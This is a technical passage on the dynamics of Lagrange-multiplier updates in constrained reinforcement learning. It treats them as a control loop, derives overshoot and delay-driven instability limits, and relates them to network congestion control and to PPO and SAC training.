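A policy network has thousands of weights or more, and nobody knows its Hessian in practice. A smaller model keeps the spring and the friction but follows only the cost and the multiplier:

$$T\,J' = -(J - J_0 + S\lambda), \qquad \lambda' = K\,(J - d).$$

The left-hand equation describes the controlled system, and the right-hand equation is the dual update. For a constant λ, the cost approaches $J_0 - S\lambda$ at a rate proportional to its distance from that value. With a policy response time of $T$ updates, the cost covers 63% of the initial distance after $T$ updates, 86% after $2T$ and 95% after $3T$.

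Both equations are at rest when $J = d$ and

$$\lambda^* = \frac{J_0 - d}{S}.$$

Write $x = J - d$ for the violation. Differentiating the left-hand equation gives $T x'' = -x' - S\lambda'$, and λ' is $Kx$, so

$$T\,x'' + x' + KS\,x = 0.$$

This is the mass on a spring again, now with constant coefficients. Its behaviour depends on a single number, the damping ratio

$$\zeta = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{KST}}.$$

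If ζ is above 1, the violation shrinks to zero without crossing it. At ζ = 1 (critical damping), it shrinks as fast as possible without oscillating. Below 1, the cost overshoots the limit and oscillates around it with shrinking swings. ζ depends only on the product $KST$, so doubling the step size, the cost sensitivity or the response time has the same effect.

The size of the overshoot follows from the timing. A control textbook from Toronto Metropolitan University derives the time of the first peak, which for a system that starts at rest is half a cycle, $\pi/(\omega_n\sqrt{1-\zeta^2})$, with $\omega_n = \sqrt{KS/T}$ here. Putting that time into the solution gives the overshoot as a fraction of the initial distance to the target:

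$$\text{overshoot} = \exp\!\left(\frac{-\pi\zeta}{\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}\right).$$

Rowell (2008) stresses in *Lecture 21*, notes for an MIT course on dynamics, that percentage overshoot depends only on the damping ratio ζ, and calculates that a 5% overshoot requires ζ = 0.69. A damping ratio of 0.5 gives 16% overshoot, 0.25 gives 44% and 0.05 gives 85%.

Sohrabi and colleagues analysed the same system for one variable and one constraint and found the same regimes. Their claim that critical damping "is not achievable by gradient ascent" and requires a proportional term is true for the setting they plotted, where the curvature, the slope of the constraint and the integral gain all have size 1 and the damping ratio is 0.5. Lowering the gain to 0.25 would bring plain gradient ascent to critical damping too, but the response would be slower. Gradient ascent cannot keep the higher gain and also avoid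 the oscillation.

### An unsafe phase, then an over-conservative one

Suppose an agent has learned its task without any constraint and its cost is 100 per episode. Training then adds a cost limit of 25, with λ starting at 0. Let $S = 50$, so each unit of λ eventually lowers the cost by 50, and let $T = 20$ updates.

The resting multiplier is (100 − 25)/50 = 1.5. Critical damping requires $KST = 1/4$, which gives $K = 0.00025$. With that gain the cost falls slowly to 25 without going below it, and is still 35 at update 141.

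When $K$ is four times larger, at 0.001, ζ is 0.5 and the cost first reaches the limit at about update 48. One full oscillation takes about 145 updates.

| Update | Cost | λ | State of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | the constraint switches on |
| 24 | 66 | 1.50 | λ reaches its resting value |
| 48 | 25 | 1.95 | the cost reaches the limit and λ peaks |
| 73 | 13 | 1.74 | the cost is at its lowest |
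| 97 | 18 | 1.50 | λ is back at its resting value |
| 121 | 25 | 1.43 | the cost is back at the limit |
| 145 | 27 | 1.46 | the second violation peaks |

At update 24, the multiplier λ already has the value it needs, and the cost would settle at 25 if λ were held there. But the policy has only partly responded, so the cost is still 66 and the dual update keeps adding to λ in proportion to the violation. Over the next 24 updates, the violations total about 450 units of cost, which at $K = 0.001$ raises λ about 0.45 above the value it needs.

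From update 48 on, λ has to fall back to 1.5. It can fall only while the cost is below the limit, so the policy has to become over-conservative first. The cost reaches a minimum about 12 units below the limit, which is the 16% of 75 that the formula gives. λ overshoots by more, 30% of its steady-state value, because it is already changing when training starts and the cost is not.

The reward lost in that phase can be estimated from λ, which measures how much reward a unit of cost is worth. If the policy at each point is the best response to some multiplier, a unit of cost is worth about 1.5 units of reward near the limit and slightly more below it. Reducing the cost to 12 units below the limit therefore loses about 20 units of reward. In the same model, meeting the constraint by bringing the cost from 100 down to 25 loses about 56, so at the bottom of the swing the agent loses about a third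 more reward than the constraint requires.

Sohrabi and colleagues describe the same two failures. If the multiplier rises too little, the constraint is ignored, and if it rises too much or falls too slowly, the constraint is enforced beyond the required level. In their image-classifier runs, plain gradient ascent removed too many connections, and the network later regained some of them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the two failures to opposite settings: a multiplier that reacts too slowly permits violations, and one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy over-conservative. In the example, a single setting produces both, with λ too low for the first 24 updates and too high for the next 73.

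A lower gain reduces the overshoot but increases the total violation. Because λ must rise from 0 to 1.5 and only violations can raise it, the violations over the whole run must add up to $1.5/K$, counting those below the limit as negative. That is 6,000 units at the critical gain and 1,500 at $K = 0.001$. At $K = 0.001$, the cost accumulates about 1,950 units above the limit before update 48, then about 520 below it by update 121. Doubling the critical gain to 0.0005 halves the total to 3,000, and the cost then dips only about 3 units below the limit.

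Raising $K$ beyond the critical value also doesn't make the loop settle any faster. Once the cost oscillates, its swings shrink as $e^{-t/2T}$, which doesn't depend on $K$. With $T = 20$, they halve about every 28 updates, whether the gain is 0.001 or 0.002. The higher gain brings the cost to the limit sooner, at about update 29, but the cost then falls to about 2.

The table also shows that λ can lag the cost by more than a quarter of a cycle. The cost is highest at update 0 and λ at update 48, about a third of the way through the 145-update cycle. λ still peaks exactly when the cost crosses the limit, but in a decaying oscillation that crossing comes more than a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaks. The lag between the peaks is 90 degrees plus arcsin ζ, or 120 degrees here. A lag close to 90 degrees, like that observed by Stooke and colleagues, therefore suggests that the loop has very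 little damping.

### What S and T stand for

The cost sensitivity $S$ describes the trade-off between reward and cost in the task. It is large if the agent can avoid hazards by giving up little reward, because a small rise in the multiplier then changes its behaviour a lot. It also depends on the units of reward, because rewards ten times larger need a multiplier ten times larger, which divides $S$ by ten. Stooke and colleagues tested this with a simple point robot whose rewards they scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without correction, training with the tenfold rewards behaved as if the controller's gains had been divided by ten.

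The response time $T$ covers everything that slows the policy's reaction to a new price. This includes the policy's step size, the number of small gradient steps per batch, and the rule that stops an update when the policy has drifted too far. In a policy with a single weight, both constants follow from Platt and Barr's equation. If $a$ is the curvature of the Lagrangian and $c$ the change in cost per unit of weight, then

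$$T = \frac{1}{\eta a}, \qquad S = \frac{c^2}{a}, \qquad \zeta = \frac{a}{2c}\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{K}}.$$

When the Lagrangian has low curvature, the policy moves slowly because the pull towards its new optimum is weak, and that optimum is also further away. Halving the curvature $a$ doubles both $T$ and $S$, which halves the damping ratio.

*Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) uses the same model, with different symbols, to study budgets for online advertising. The loop oscillates if the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's exceeds $a^2/4c^2$, which is the condition $KST > 1/4$ in the paper's symbols. With $a = c = 1$ and a ratio of 100, ζ is about 0.05, each cycle takes about 630 updates, and the swings take about 1,500 updates to halve.

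Baelde also collected the default step sizes of three widely used codebases. OpenAI's original Safety Gym baselines use 0.0003 for the policy and 0.05 for the multiplier, a ratio of 167. OmniSafe and SafePO use 0.0003 and 0.035, a ratio of 117. Baelde places all three on the oscillating side.

The evidence for that is weaker than the ratios suggest. The threshold depends on $a$ and $c$, which cannot be determined from the step sizes. Adam rescales the steps, so the configured values are not the model's $K$ and η. A training iteration also takes many policy steps for each multiplier step. With the 400 that Spoor and colleagues allow, a ratio of 117 would fall to about 0.3 per iteration, close to the threshold of 0.25 for $a = c$. Baelde calls the tabulated ratios upper bounds. The ratios show that the default settings do not ensure the slow multiplier that the usual convergence proofs require,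 but they do not show how strongly any particular task will oscillate.

### Where the model stops working

The linear model describes training only near one equilibrium, and it allows the cost to go below zero. At $K = 0.004$ it predicts a minimum cost of −8, which no policy can have. In a real task, the effect of λ on cost must weaken as the cost approaches zero, so the cost falls less far than the model predicts. But the recovery can take longer than predicted, because the violation can never be below $-d$. With a limit of $d = 25$ and $K = 0.001$, λ can fall by at most 0.025 per update, while in the example it begins by rising 0.075 per update.

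The equations also hold only while λ stays above zero, as it does in the example after the first update. With weaker damping, λ would swing down to zero. Reducing the whole network to one weight is another approximation. Baelde notes that the reduction is exact only in special cases, such as when the direction in which cost changes fastest is also a principal direction of the Lagrangian's curvature, and does not establish how good it is otherwise. A policy with many weights has many response times, which $T$ replaces with a single one.

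The disturbance-rejection model of Zhang and colleagues, in which λ drives the cost's acceleration, is also only "a local abstraction", in their words. Under pure integral control, if λ acts on acceleration and nothing else resists the motion, the violation obeys $x''' = -Kx$ and its oscillations grow for every positive $K$, whereas in the two-equation model they always die out. Zhang and colleagues put any resistance into a general disturbance term, so their model by itself does not predict whether the oscillations grow or die out.

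Many algorithms limit how far one update can change the policy's action probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues convert that limit into a bound on how much the cost can change. A tight bound would help to estimate $T$, but with their limit of 0.02 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 40 times the largest possible discounted cost. $T$ therefore has to be estimated by observing how the cost responds when λ changes.

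Two assumptions in the equations affect the model's qualitative predictions as well as its exact numbers. The first is that the cost starts responding as soon as λ changes. A real loop has some dead time, a pure delay that can make the oscillations grow. The second is that $J_0$ is constant, although an agent that is still learning to earn reward keeps raising it. That drift is a likely reason why Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations shrink as they increased the step size, while the model with a fixed $J_0$ predicts deeper overshoot.

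## How delay makes the oscillation worse

In the two-equation model, the swings in cost die out for any step size $K$, because the cost starts to respond as soon as λ changes. If the cost starts to respond only after a delay, a large enough $K$ makes the swings grow.

### What slows the loop

The policy adapts gradually to a new multiplier λ, at a pace set by its response time $T$. A change in the policy may also take a number of updates, the dead time τ, to have any effect on the measured cost, for example because the average still includes episodes from older policies. And λ changes only once per training iteration, so it goes slightly out of date between updates.

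In a shower, dead time is the wait while the cold water already in the pipe runs out, and gradual response is the slow warming that follows. Someone who keeps turning up the heat during the wait gets scalded. Similarly, the dual update keeps raising λ before its earlier increases have taken effect, so λ overshoots.

Each of these delays adds phase lag to the integrator's 90 degrees. If λ oscillates at frequency ω, a policy that responds gradually makes the cost oscillate with an extra lag of arctan(ω$T$) and an amplitude smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\omega^2T^2}$. Dead time adds ωτ radians of lag. The update interval adds ω/2 radians, because λ stays fixed for a whole update and so is on average half an update old.

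| Source of lag | Phase lag | In a 160-update cycle | In a 40-update cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | 90° | 90° | 90° |
| Gradual response, $T$ = 20 | arctan(ω$T$) | 38° | 72° |
| Dead time, τ = 10 | ωτ | 22.5° | 90° |
| Update interval | ω/2 | 1° | 4.5° |

Gradual response adds at most 90 degrees of lag and also shrinks fast swings. In the 40-update cycle, the cost swings only 30% as much as it would if the policy had time to adapt fully. But Åström and Murray show in the chapter *Frequency Domain Analysis* that dead time, which is a pure delay, leaves the size of a swing unchanged at every frequency, while its lag grows in proportion to the frequency.

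The total lag around the loop determines whether the loop counteracts a swing in cost or reinforces it. The controller turns a swing in cost into a swing in λ, and the policy turns that into a new swing in cost of the opposite sign. With no lag, the new swing would cancel the old one. With a lag of 180 degrees, it arrives half a cycle late, which reverses its sign again, so it reinforces the old swing. If it is also at least as large as the old swing, the oscillation sustains itself. The integrator alone contributes 90 degrees of lag.

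### An instant policy with a late measurement

The simplest loop with dead time has a policy that adapts at once to each new λ, so that $T = 0$, and a cost signal that shows the result τ updates later:

$$J(t) = J_0 - S\lambda(t-\tau).$$

The violation $x = J - d$ then changes at the rate $-S\lambda'(t-\tau)$. Since λ' is $K$ times the violation,

$$x'(t) = -KS\,x(t-\tau).$$

The speed at which the cost falls now depends on how large the violation was τ updates ago.

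Suppose the limit is 25, the cost at λ = 0 is 45, $S = 50$, $K = 0.001$ and the dead time is 20 updates. To bring the cost down to the limit, λ must reach 0.4. For the first 20 updates the measured cost stays at 45 and λ climbs by 0.02 per update, so λ reaches 0.4 just as its first effect appears. The cost takes another 20 updates to fall to 25, and by then λ is 0.6. The cost keeps falling until it reaches 15 at update 60. Without dead time, it would have approached 25 from above and never crossed it.

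To find where the swings stop dying out, try a swing of constant size, $x = \sin(\omega t)$. The left side of the equation becomes $\omega\cos(\omega t)$ and the right side $-KS\sin(\omega t - \omega\tau)$. A sine that is upside down and a quarter of a cycle late is a cosine, so the two sides match if

$$\omega\tau = \frac{\pi}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \omega = KS, \qquad\text{which together give}\qquad KS\tau = \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.57.$$

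At this boundary, each cycle lasts exactly four times the dead time. With $KS = 0.05$, as in the example, the boundary is at a dead time of about 31 updates, and each cycle lasts about 126 updates.

A swing that changes size, $x = e^{\sigma t}\sin(\omega t)$, shows which side of the boundary is stable. Putting it into the equation and matching the sine and cosine parts gives

$$\sigma = -KS\,e^{-\sigma\tau}\cos\omega\tau, \qquad \omega = KS\,e^{-\sigma\tau}\sin\omega\tau.$$

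If the swing grows, σ is positive, so $\cos\omega\tau$ must be negative and ωτ more than π/2. The second equation then gives $KS\tau = \omega\tau\,e^{\sigma\tau}/\sin\omega\tau$, which is also more than π/2. So no swing can grow while $KS\tau$ is below π/2, and some swing grows when $KS\tau$ is above π/2.

Avoiding oscillation altogether requires a much smaller step size. If the violation shrinks steadily as $e^{-rt}$, the equation requires $KS\tau = r\tau\,e^{-r\tau}$. The right side has a maximum of $1/e \approx 0.37$, at $r\tau = 1$. If $KS\tau$ is above 0.37, the violation cannot shrink steadily, and the cost swings past the limit. The 20-update example has $KS\tau = 1$, so it oscillates, but its swings die out. To settle without oscillating at the same $K$, it would need a dead time of 7 updates or less.

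### Updates in whole steps

The multiplier moves in jumps, and jumps can cause oscillation even when the policy adapts at once and the measurement has no dead time. Each update then changes the violation by the same factor:

$$x_{k+1} = (1 - KS)\,x_k.$$

The violation dies out only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so $KS$ must be below 2. If $KS$ is at most 1, the factor is not negative and the cost never crosses the limit. At $KS = 1$, the cost reaches the limit in one update. At $KS = 1.5$, a violation of 40 becomes −20, then 10, then −5. At $KS = 2$, it alternates between 40 and −40 forever.

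The phase lags give the same boundary. The fastest oscillation that updates can produce has a period of two updates, one above the limit and one below. At that frequency, the half-update lag is 90 degrees and the integrator adds another 90, for a total of 180.

The running example easily meets the condition, since $S = 50$ and $K = 0.001$ give $KS = 0.05$, one fortieth of the boundary value. But $S$ depends on the task and the scale of its rewards, so the margin may be much smaller in other settings. With the same $S$, the step size of 0.035 from SafePO's worked example would give $KS = 1.75$ under the plain rule, and each update would reverse the violation's sign and shrink it to three quarters of its size.

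One update of dead time halves the boundary. Updating λ after the policy is enough to cause it, because the policy then trains with a multiplier that does not yet include the latest batch, and

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - KS\,x_{k-1}.$$

At $KS = 1$ and a starting violation of 20, the violations now cycle through 20, 20, 0, −20, −20, 0 indefinitely. If λ had been updated first, the same step size would have met the limit after one update. Avoiding oscillation now requires $KS$ of at most 0.25 instead of 1.

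Sohrabi and colleagues cite similar results for bilinear games, which are simple two-player problems with nothing to damp oscillations. Updating the players in turn keeps their values bounded, while updating both at once from old values makes them diverge. Partly for this reason, Sohrabi and colleagues update the multiplier first in their method.

For a dead time of $m$ whole updates, adding up the lags gives the general condition

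$$KS < 2\sin\!\left(\frac{90^\circ}{2m+1}\right).$$

For $m = 10$ the bound is 0.149, and the continuous formula gives 0.157. So once the dead time is more than a few updates, changing λ in discrete steps has little effect on the bound.

### Phase margin and the limit on step size

Real policies adapt gradually, so the two-equation model needs both $T$ and τ. The only change to the model is that the cost now responds to λ after a delay of τ updates. Control engineers judge such a loop by its crossover frequency and its phase margin. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which a swing comes back from one trip around the loop at its original size, while slower swings come back larger and faster ones smaller. The phase margin is 180 degrees minus the total lag at that frequency.

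Here, one trip round the loop multiplies a swing by $KS/(\omega\sqrt{1+\omega^2T^2})$, so the crossover frequency is the solution of

$$\omega\sqrt{1+\omega^2T^2} = KS,$$

and the phase margin is

$$\varphi = 90^\circ - \arctan(\omega T) - \omega\tau.$$

With $S = 50$, $T = 20$ and $K = 0.001$ again, the solution is ω ≈ 0.039 radians per update, a cycle of about 160 updates. At this frequency the policy lags by about 38 degrees, so the phase margin without dead time is about 52 degrees. Each update of dead time reduces the margin by 2.25 degrees, so about 23 updates reduce it to zero.

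The margin decreases linearly with dead time, while the damping decreases nonlinearly. The next table comes from solving the delayed equations for their slowest-decaying oscillation.

| Dead time (updates) | Phase margin | Length of a cycle | What happens to the swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52° | 145 updates | halve every 28 updates |
| 10 | 29° | 138 updates | halve every 60 updates |
| 20 | 7° | 153 updates | halve every 370 updates |
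| 23 | 0° | 160 updates | stay the same size |
| 30 | −16° | 177 updates | double every 230 updates |

Swings that halve every 370 updates would still have about 4% of their original size after 1,750 updates, the length of the runs by Spoor and colleagues. On a training curve, 20 and 23 updates of dead time would be hard to tell apart for the first few hundred updates. With 30 updates of dead time, the swings could not keep doubling forever in real training, because neither the cost nor λ can go below zero.

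Åström and Murray call a phase margin of 30 to 60 degrees reasonable. The example loop's margin is within that range with no dead time and just below it with a dead time of 10 updates. Åström and Murray also warn against relying on phase margin alone. One of their examples has a margin of 70 degrees but still oscillates strongly, because the controlled system has a resonance at another frequency. The two-equation model has no resonances, but a policy network with many different response times might be more complicated.

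Changing the step size moves the crossover frequency, and with it both lags.

| $K$ | Cycle length at crossover | Phase margin without dead time | Dead time that uses it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 517 updates | 76° | 110 updates |
| 0.0005 | 276 updates | 66° | 50 updates |
| 0.001 | 160 updates | 52° | 23 updates |
| 0.002 | 101 updates | 39° | 11 updates |
| 0.004 | 67 updates | 28° | 5 updates |

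Doubling $K$ from 0.001 to 0.002 cuts the tolerable dead time from about 23 updates to about 11. The loop oscillates faster with the larger $K$, and the policy's own lag is larger at the higher frequency, which leaves less margin. Each update of dead time is also a larger part of the shorter cycle, so it uses up the margin faster.

Multiplying the first column by $S$ and by the last column gives numbers between 1.0 and 1.4, and there is an exact reason for this. Without dead time, the sine of the phase margin φ is $1/\sqrt{1+\omega^2T^2}$, so the crossover condition becomes $KS = \omega/\sin\varphi$. The dead time that uses up the margin is φ/ω, with φ in radians. Multiplying the two gives the boundary

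$$KS\tau = \frac{\varphi}{\sin\varphi}.$$

Since φ is between 0 and π/2, the right side is between 1 and π/2. The upper end corresponds to a policy that responds instantly, and the lower end to one so slow that the loop has almost no margin even without the delay. So for any response time, the loop is stable when $K$ is below $1/(S\tau)$ and unstable when $K$ is above $1.57/(S\tau)$.

A slow policy makes the swings last longer, but by itself it puts no cap on $K$. Dead time does, and doubling the dead time halves the cap. If 20 updates pass before the cost shows any change and $S$ is 50, any $K$ up to 0.001 is stable, and by 0.0016 the loop is unstable however fast the policy adapts. A higher $K$ still brings the cost down to the cost limit sooner, but above the cap each swing is larger than the one before.

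A usable step size must be well below the cap. Åström and Murray give a rule that also applies to other controllers. If the designer wants a phase margin of 60 degrees and the loop behaves like a plain integrator near its crossover frequency, the dead time may add at most 30 degrees (0.52 radians) of phase lag. The instant policy has a crossover frequency of exactly $KS$, so the rule requires $KS\tau \le 0.52$, a third of the value at which the loop becomes unstable.

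Another option is to reduce the lag in the controller. Zhang and colleagues add an observer, a component that uses recent costs to estimate disturbances to the cost, and let the multiplier counteract the estimate. They prove that if the observer reacts fast enough, its estimate has a smaller error than that of integral control at every frequency, and if it reacts faster still, less phase lag as well. But their model of training contains no dead time, so the proof does not show how much dead time their loop could tolerate.

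### The same loop on the internet

Internet engineers worked out these limits about two decades earlier and with more rigour, because prices sent across a network always reach the senders late. Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, analysed bandwidth prices that follow the dual update, with each link's capacity as the constraint. Each sender chooses the rate that maximises the value of its traffic minus what it pays for bandwidth. The senders play the role of a policy that adapts instantly.

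Low and Lapsley proved that, with synchronous updates and no delay, prices and rates converge to the optimum if the step size is below a bound. The bound falls as the longest route gets longer, as more senders share the most congested link, and as senders react more strongly to prices. For a single link, the bound limits $KS$. If each of $N$ senders cuts its rate by $a$ for every unit of price, then $S = Na$, so with ten times as many senders the maximum step size is a tenth as large.

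Their second theorem allows delays that differ between links and senders and vary over time, as long as the delays have an upper bound. Links may also average several old measurements instead of using the latest. The prices still converge to the optimum if the step size is "sufficiently small".

Karbowski (2002), in *Correction to Low and Lapsley's article "Optimization Flow Control, I"*, found a mistake in the proof. One step relied on an inequality that fails for long enough delays, as a short numerical counterexample showed. The repaired proof makes the role of delay explicit. It works as long as

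$$\frac{1}{K} > A_1 + 2A_2 t_0,$$

where $t_0$ is the bound on the delay and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are constants of the network. Once the delay term dominates, doubling the delay halves the step size for which the proof holds. This is the same relation as $K < 1/(S\tau)$, but for a whole network and without the assumption that the system is near its resting point.

Low and Lapsley also built a small prototype on two PCs, with three senders that started 40 seconds apart and prices that updated every half second. The measured rates stayed close to the theoretical optimum as senders joined and left, and total traffic stayed near its target of 200 packets per half second. This confirms that the price rule works when conditions change slowly, but they did not test step sizes near the limit.

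Paganini, Doyle and Low (2001), in *Scalable Laws for Stable Network Congestion Control*, give a limit on the step size. For one link and one sender, an integrator combined with a delay becomes unstable as the delay grows, unless the gain shrinks as one over the delay. With that scaling, every such loop behaves identically except that longer delays stretch its response in time. The loop is stable if the gain times the delay is below π/2. Kelly (2003), in *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control*, shows the borderline case for a closely related rule in which the senders do the averaging. The sending rate follows a sine wave with a period of four round-trip times, matching the four dead times in the trial sinusoid.

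A whole network is harder to stabilize, because adding senders raises the overall gain and no link or sender knows how many senders there are. *Congestion control for high performance, stability and fairness in general networks* (Paganini, Wang and colleagues, 2003) gives scaling rules that solve this. At equilibrium the senders' rates on a busy link add up to its capacity, so the number of senders cancels out if each link divides its gain by its capacity and each sender makes its response proportional to its own rate. Each sender also divides its response by its round-trip time and by the number of congested links on its route. The loop is then stable for any network, capacities and delays, provided that a constant in each sender's rule stays below π/2. The theorem covers only small disturbances around equilibrium.

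Their argument does not extend to loops with a second pure integrator, as Paganini and colleagues had pointed out two years earlier. Two integrators produce a phase lag of 180 degrees even without delay, which leaves no phase margin to absorb one. The undamped model of Zhang and colleagues has three integrators in its loop, so its oscillations grow even without delay.

In the 2003 paper, Paganini and colleagues aimed for a stable loop close to the stability limit, since that gives the fastest response whose steady state engineers can still predict. Some network engineers had argued that oscillation might be acceptable in return for fast control. Paganini and colleagues replied that a loop past the limit has no predictable behaviour, and that evidence of harmless oscillation could only be anecdotal. Constrained training calls for more caution because its $S$ and τ are uncertain, so a loop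 that looks close to the limit may already be past it.

Delay also caused oscillation in internet traffic. *Dynamics of TCP/RED and a Scalable Control* (Low, Paganini and colleagues, 2002) analysed TCP, the protocol that sets how fast most computers send data, together with RED, a scheme in which routers signal congestion early. It found that the movements of queues and sending rates depended mainly on whether the feedback loop was stable, not on random traffic or TCP's probing for spare capacity. The loop became unstable when delay increased, and also when links got faster. Senders at high rates change their traffic more in response to the same congestion signal, so extra capacity acts like a larger $S$. This suggests a way to test whether a jagged cost curve in constrained training is only noise, as is commonly assumed. Using more episodes per batch should reduce sampling noise, but swings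 from an unstable loop would persist.

Kelly distinguishes the instability caused by high gain combined with delay from the large variations that random feedback causes even in a stable loop. Kelly describes a compromise in which delay limits the speed of adjustment on long routes and random variation limits it on short ones. A cost average from 20 episodes is also noisy, so a training loop with very little dead time may still need a small $K$.

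The network results are hard to apply directly for two reasons. First, the proofs assume that each sender has a well-behaved, strictly concave value function and responds to a price with its exact best rate, whereas a policy network takes many noisy steps towards an optimum that may not be unique. Second, a sender can divide its response by its measured round-trip time, but a training program has no such measurement of τ or $S$, and a fixed $K$ does not adjust when either changes during a run.

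## Where the delay comes from: policy learning and cost estimates

The response time $T$ and the dead time τ are hard to measure, but their causes are easier to identify. After λ rises, the policy has to change, the new policy has to incur less cost, and the cost estimate used in the dual update has to reflect the decrease. Algorithms handle these steps differently, so two algorithms with the same $K$ can have very different delays.

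### How far the policy can move in one update

PPO's clipped objective removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% from its value under the policy that collected the batch. The early-stopping rule usually ends an update when the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, exceeds a threshold such as 0.02.

Suppose the policy draws a steering command from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If an update moves the mean by $m$ and leaves σ alone, the KL divergence is $m^2/2\sigma^2$, so a limit of 0.02 per update allows $m = 0.2\sigma$. If the robot must shift its mean steering command by two standard deviations to clear a hazard, it needs at least ten updates, however high λ is. With 12 motors whose mean commands all shift equally, each can shift by only about 0.06σ per update.

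The limit also tightens during training, because σ usually shrinks as the policy becomes less random. If σ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the largest step falls from 0.1 to 0.02, and the same change in behaviour takes five times as many updates. A value of $K$ that worked at the start of a run may therefore be too high later.

A limit on the policy's speed lengthens $T$ but adds nothing to τ, because the policy starts moving at the first update. Under the limit, a change twice as large takes about twice as long, so wide swings lag more than narrow ones. The limit therefore does not fit the two-equation model exactly, since in that model large and small changes take equally long.

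PPO is an on-policy method, so it discards each batch after one update. Off-policy methods keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples of it, so they need far fewer interactions with the environment. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a common off-policy method, and SAC-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier to it. SAC has no clipping, and the policy's learning rate and the number of training steps determine how fast the policy changes.

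### A critic trained on earlier policies

PPO-Lagrangian computes cost advantages with a critic last trained on the previous batch, so the critic's estimates reflect the previous policy.

Newly measured costs correct part of this. Under the usual formula, generalised advantage estimation, a cost measured $k$ steps after an action has a weight of $(0.99 \times 0.95)^k$ with common settings, which is 0.74 after 5 steps, 0.35 after 17 and 0.05 after 50. If an action leads to a collision 5 steps later, most of the collision's cost counts directly, but if the collision comes 200 steps later, almost all of it counts through the critic's forecast.

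A higher λ immediately gives more weight to the critic's predictions, so the policy responds to λ even when the critic is outdated. But the response may be too weak or directed at hazards that the current policy no longer goes near.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, studied an extreme case, in which all of the critic's data predated online training. They trained a policy and its critics on a fixed dataset, then continued with a standard online algorithm. On a simulated task with a cost limit of 20, the cost stayed far below the limit for a long time while the reward stayed low. The run did worse than one that started from random weights.

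They give two reasons for the delay. Most of the dataset was safe, so the critic predicted almost no cost for familiar actions, while the pretraining method deliberately raised its cost estimates for unfamiliar ones. The policy therefore kept to familiar actions. The multiplier also did not match the pretrained policy, and they argue that the dual update can be slow to correct this even with accurate critics. Their own method re-evaluates the pretrained policy before online training and adjusts λ with a PID controller. It quickly reached a much higher return within the cost limit, but because it changes both the critic and the multiplier update, the comparison does not show how much of the delay came from the critic.

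### How bootstrapping spreads new costs

A critic in an off-policy method usually learns by bootstrapping. Its training target for a state is the cost of the next step plus γ times its own estimate for the state that follows. To keep learning stable, the estimate for the following state comes from a target network, a copy of the critic that changes slowly. In the experiments in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022), the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic at each training step, so it takes 200 steps to cover 63% of a change in the critic.

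Suppose a new policy begins to touch a hazard 20 environment steps after a junction. The critic quickly learns the cost for the state just before the hazard. The cost then spreads back through the target network one state at a time, with a lag of about 200 training steps per state, and takes about 4,000 training steps to reach the junction. Because the lags come one after another, the junction's estimate makes less than 1% of its change in the first 2,000 training steps and about 87% by step 5,000, which is close to a pure dead time. This calculation assumes that the critic always fits its target exactly. A real network fits more slowly, but it also generalises between similar states, which can make the cost spread faster.

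A change that affects every state is slower still. If a policy incurs a cost of $c$ at each step, and $\nu$ is the target network's rate, the target network's estimate $\bar Q$ changes by

$$\bar Q \leftarrow \bar Q + \nu\,\bigl(c + \gamma\bar Q - \bar Q\bigr) = \bar Q + \nu\,\bigl(c - (1-\gamma)\bar Q\bigr).$$

The cost estimate approaches its final value $c/(1-\gamma)$ at a rate of $\nu(1-\gamma)$ per step. With $\nu = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes 20,000 training steps to cover 63% of a change, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ it takes 2,000.

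Whether that is long depends on how often λ changes. In one of their two environments, Roy and colleagues use γ = 0.9, train the agent once every 200 environment steps and update λ once every 2,000. The agent therefore trains ten times per dual update, so 2,000 training steps span 200 dual updates. Fortunately, their method does not use the critic to update λ.

### Old experience in the cost signal

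Roy and colleagues use a replay buffer that holds a million steps in the same environment. Once it is full, the average sample is 500,000 steps old, or 250 dual updates. If λ were updated using the average cost over the whole buffer, it would respond to behaviour that the policy might have stopped producing long ago.

A critic can partly correct for this. The program samples old states from the buffer, draws new actions from the current policy and uses the critic to estimate their cost. Only the actions are then up to date, so after a robot has learned to keep away from hazards, its cost estimate still includes many states near them.

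Roy and colleagues encountered the problem while adapting SAC to tasks from video games. In preliminary experiments, they updated the multipliers very frequently on a large set of samples, many of them from earlier policies. They report "significant overshoot" and difficulty getting the multipliers to settle, but they give no data for these experiments, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Besides using older samples, frequent dual updates can be expected to cause overshoot because they raise the effective gain. Suppose each dual update uses the average of the last $N$ steps. If λ is updated once every $N$ steps, each step's violation enters one update. If λ is updated at every step, the same violation enters $N$ updates, so λ moves $N$ times as far for the same experience. The frequent updates therefore combined older data with a higher effective gain, and the observation does not separate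 their effects.

In their final settings, they update the multipliers once every 2,000 steps, using data from the last 2,000 steps. They describe this as a compromise between noise, freshness and the number of interactions. In their larger environment, however, they update the multipliers at every step using the last 5,000 steps, with a multiplier learning rate of 0.00005 instead of 0.03. The agent learned the task and met its constraints over 50 million steps, so overlapping samples do not always prevent convergence.

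On-policy methods have no replay buffer, but they can still use old cost data. If a program averages the last 100 episodes and collects 20 per update, its cost estimate covers five updates and is on average two updates old. A moving average is less harmful than a dead time of the same average age because it also shrinks fast swings. For a policy that adapts instantly, an average over $W$ updates makes the loop unstable at $KSW = \pi^2/2$, or an average age of $2.47/KS$, compared with $1.57/KS$ for a pure dead time.

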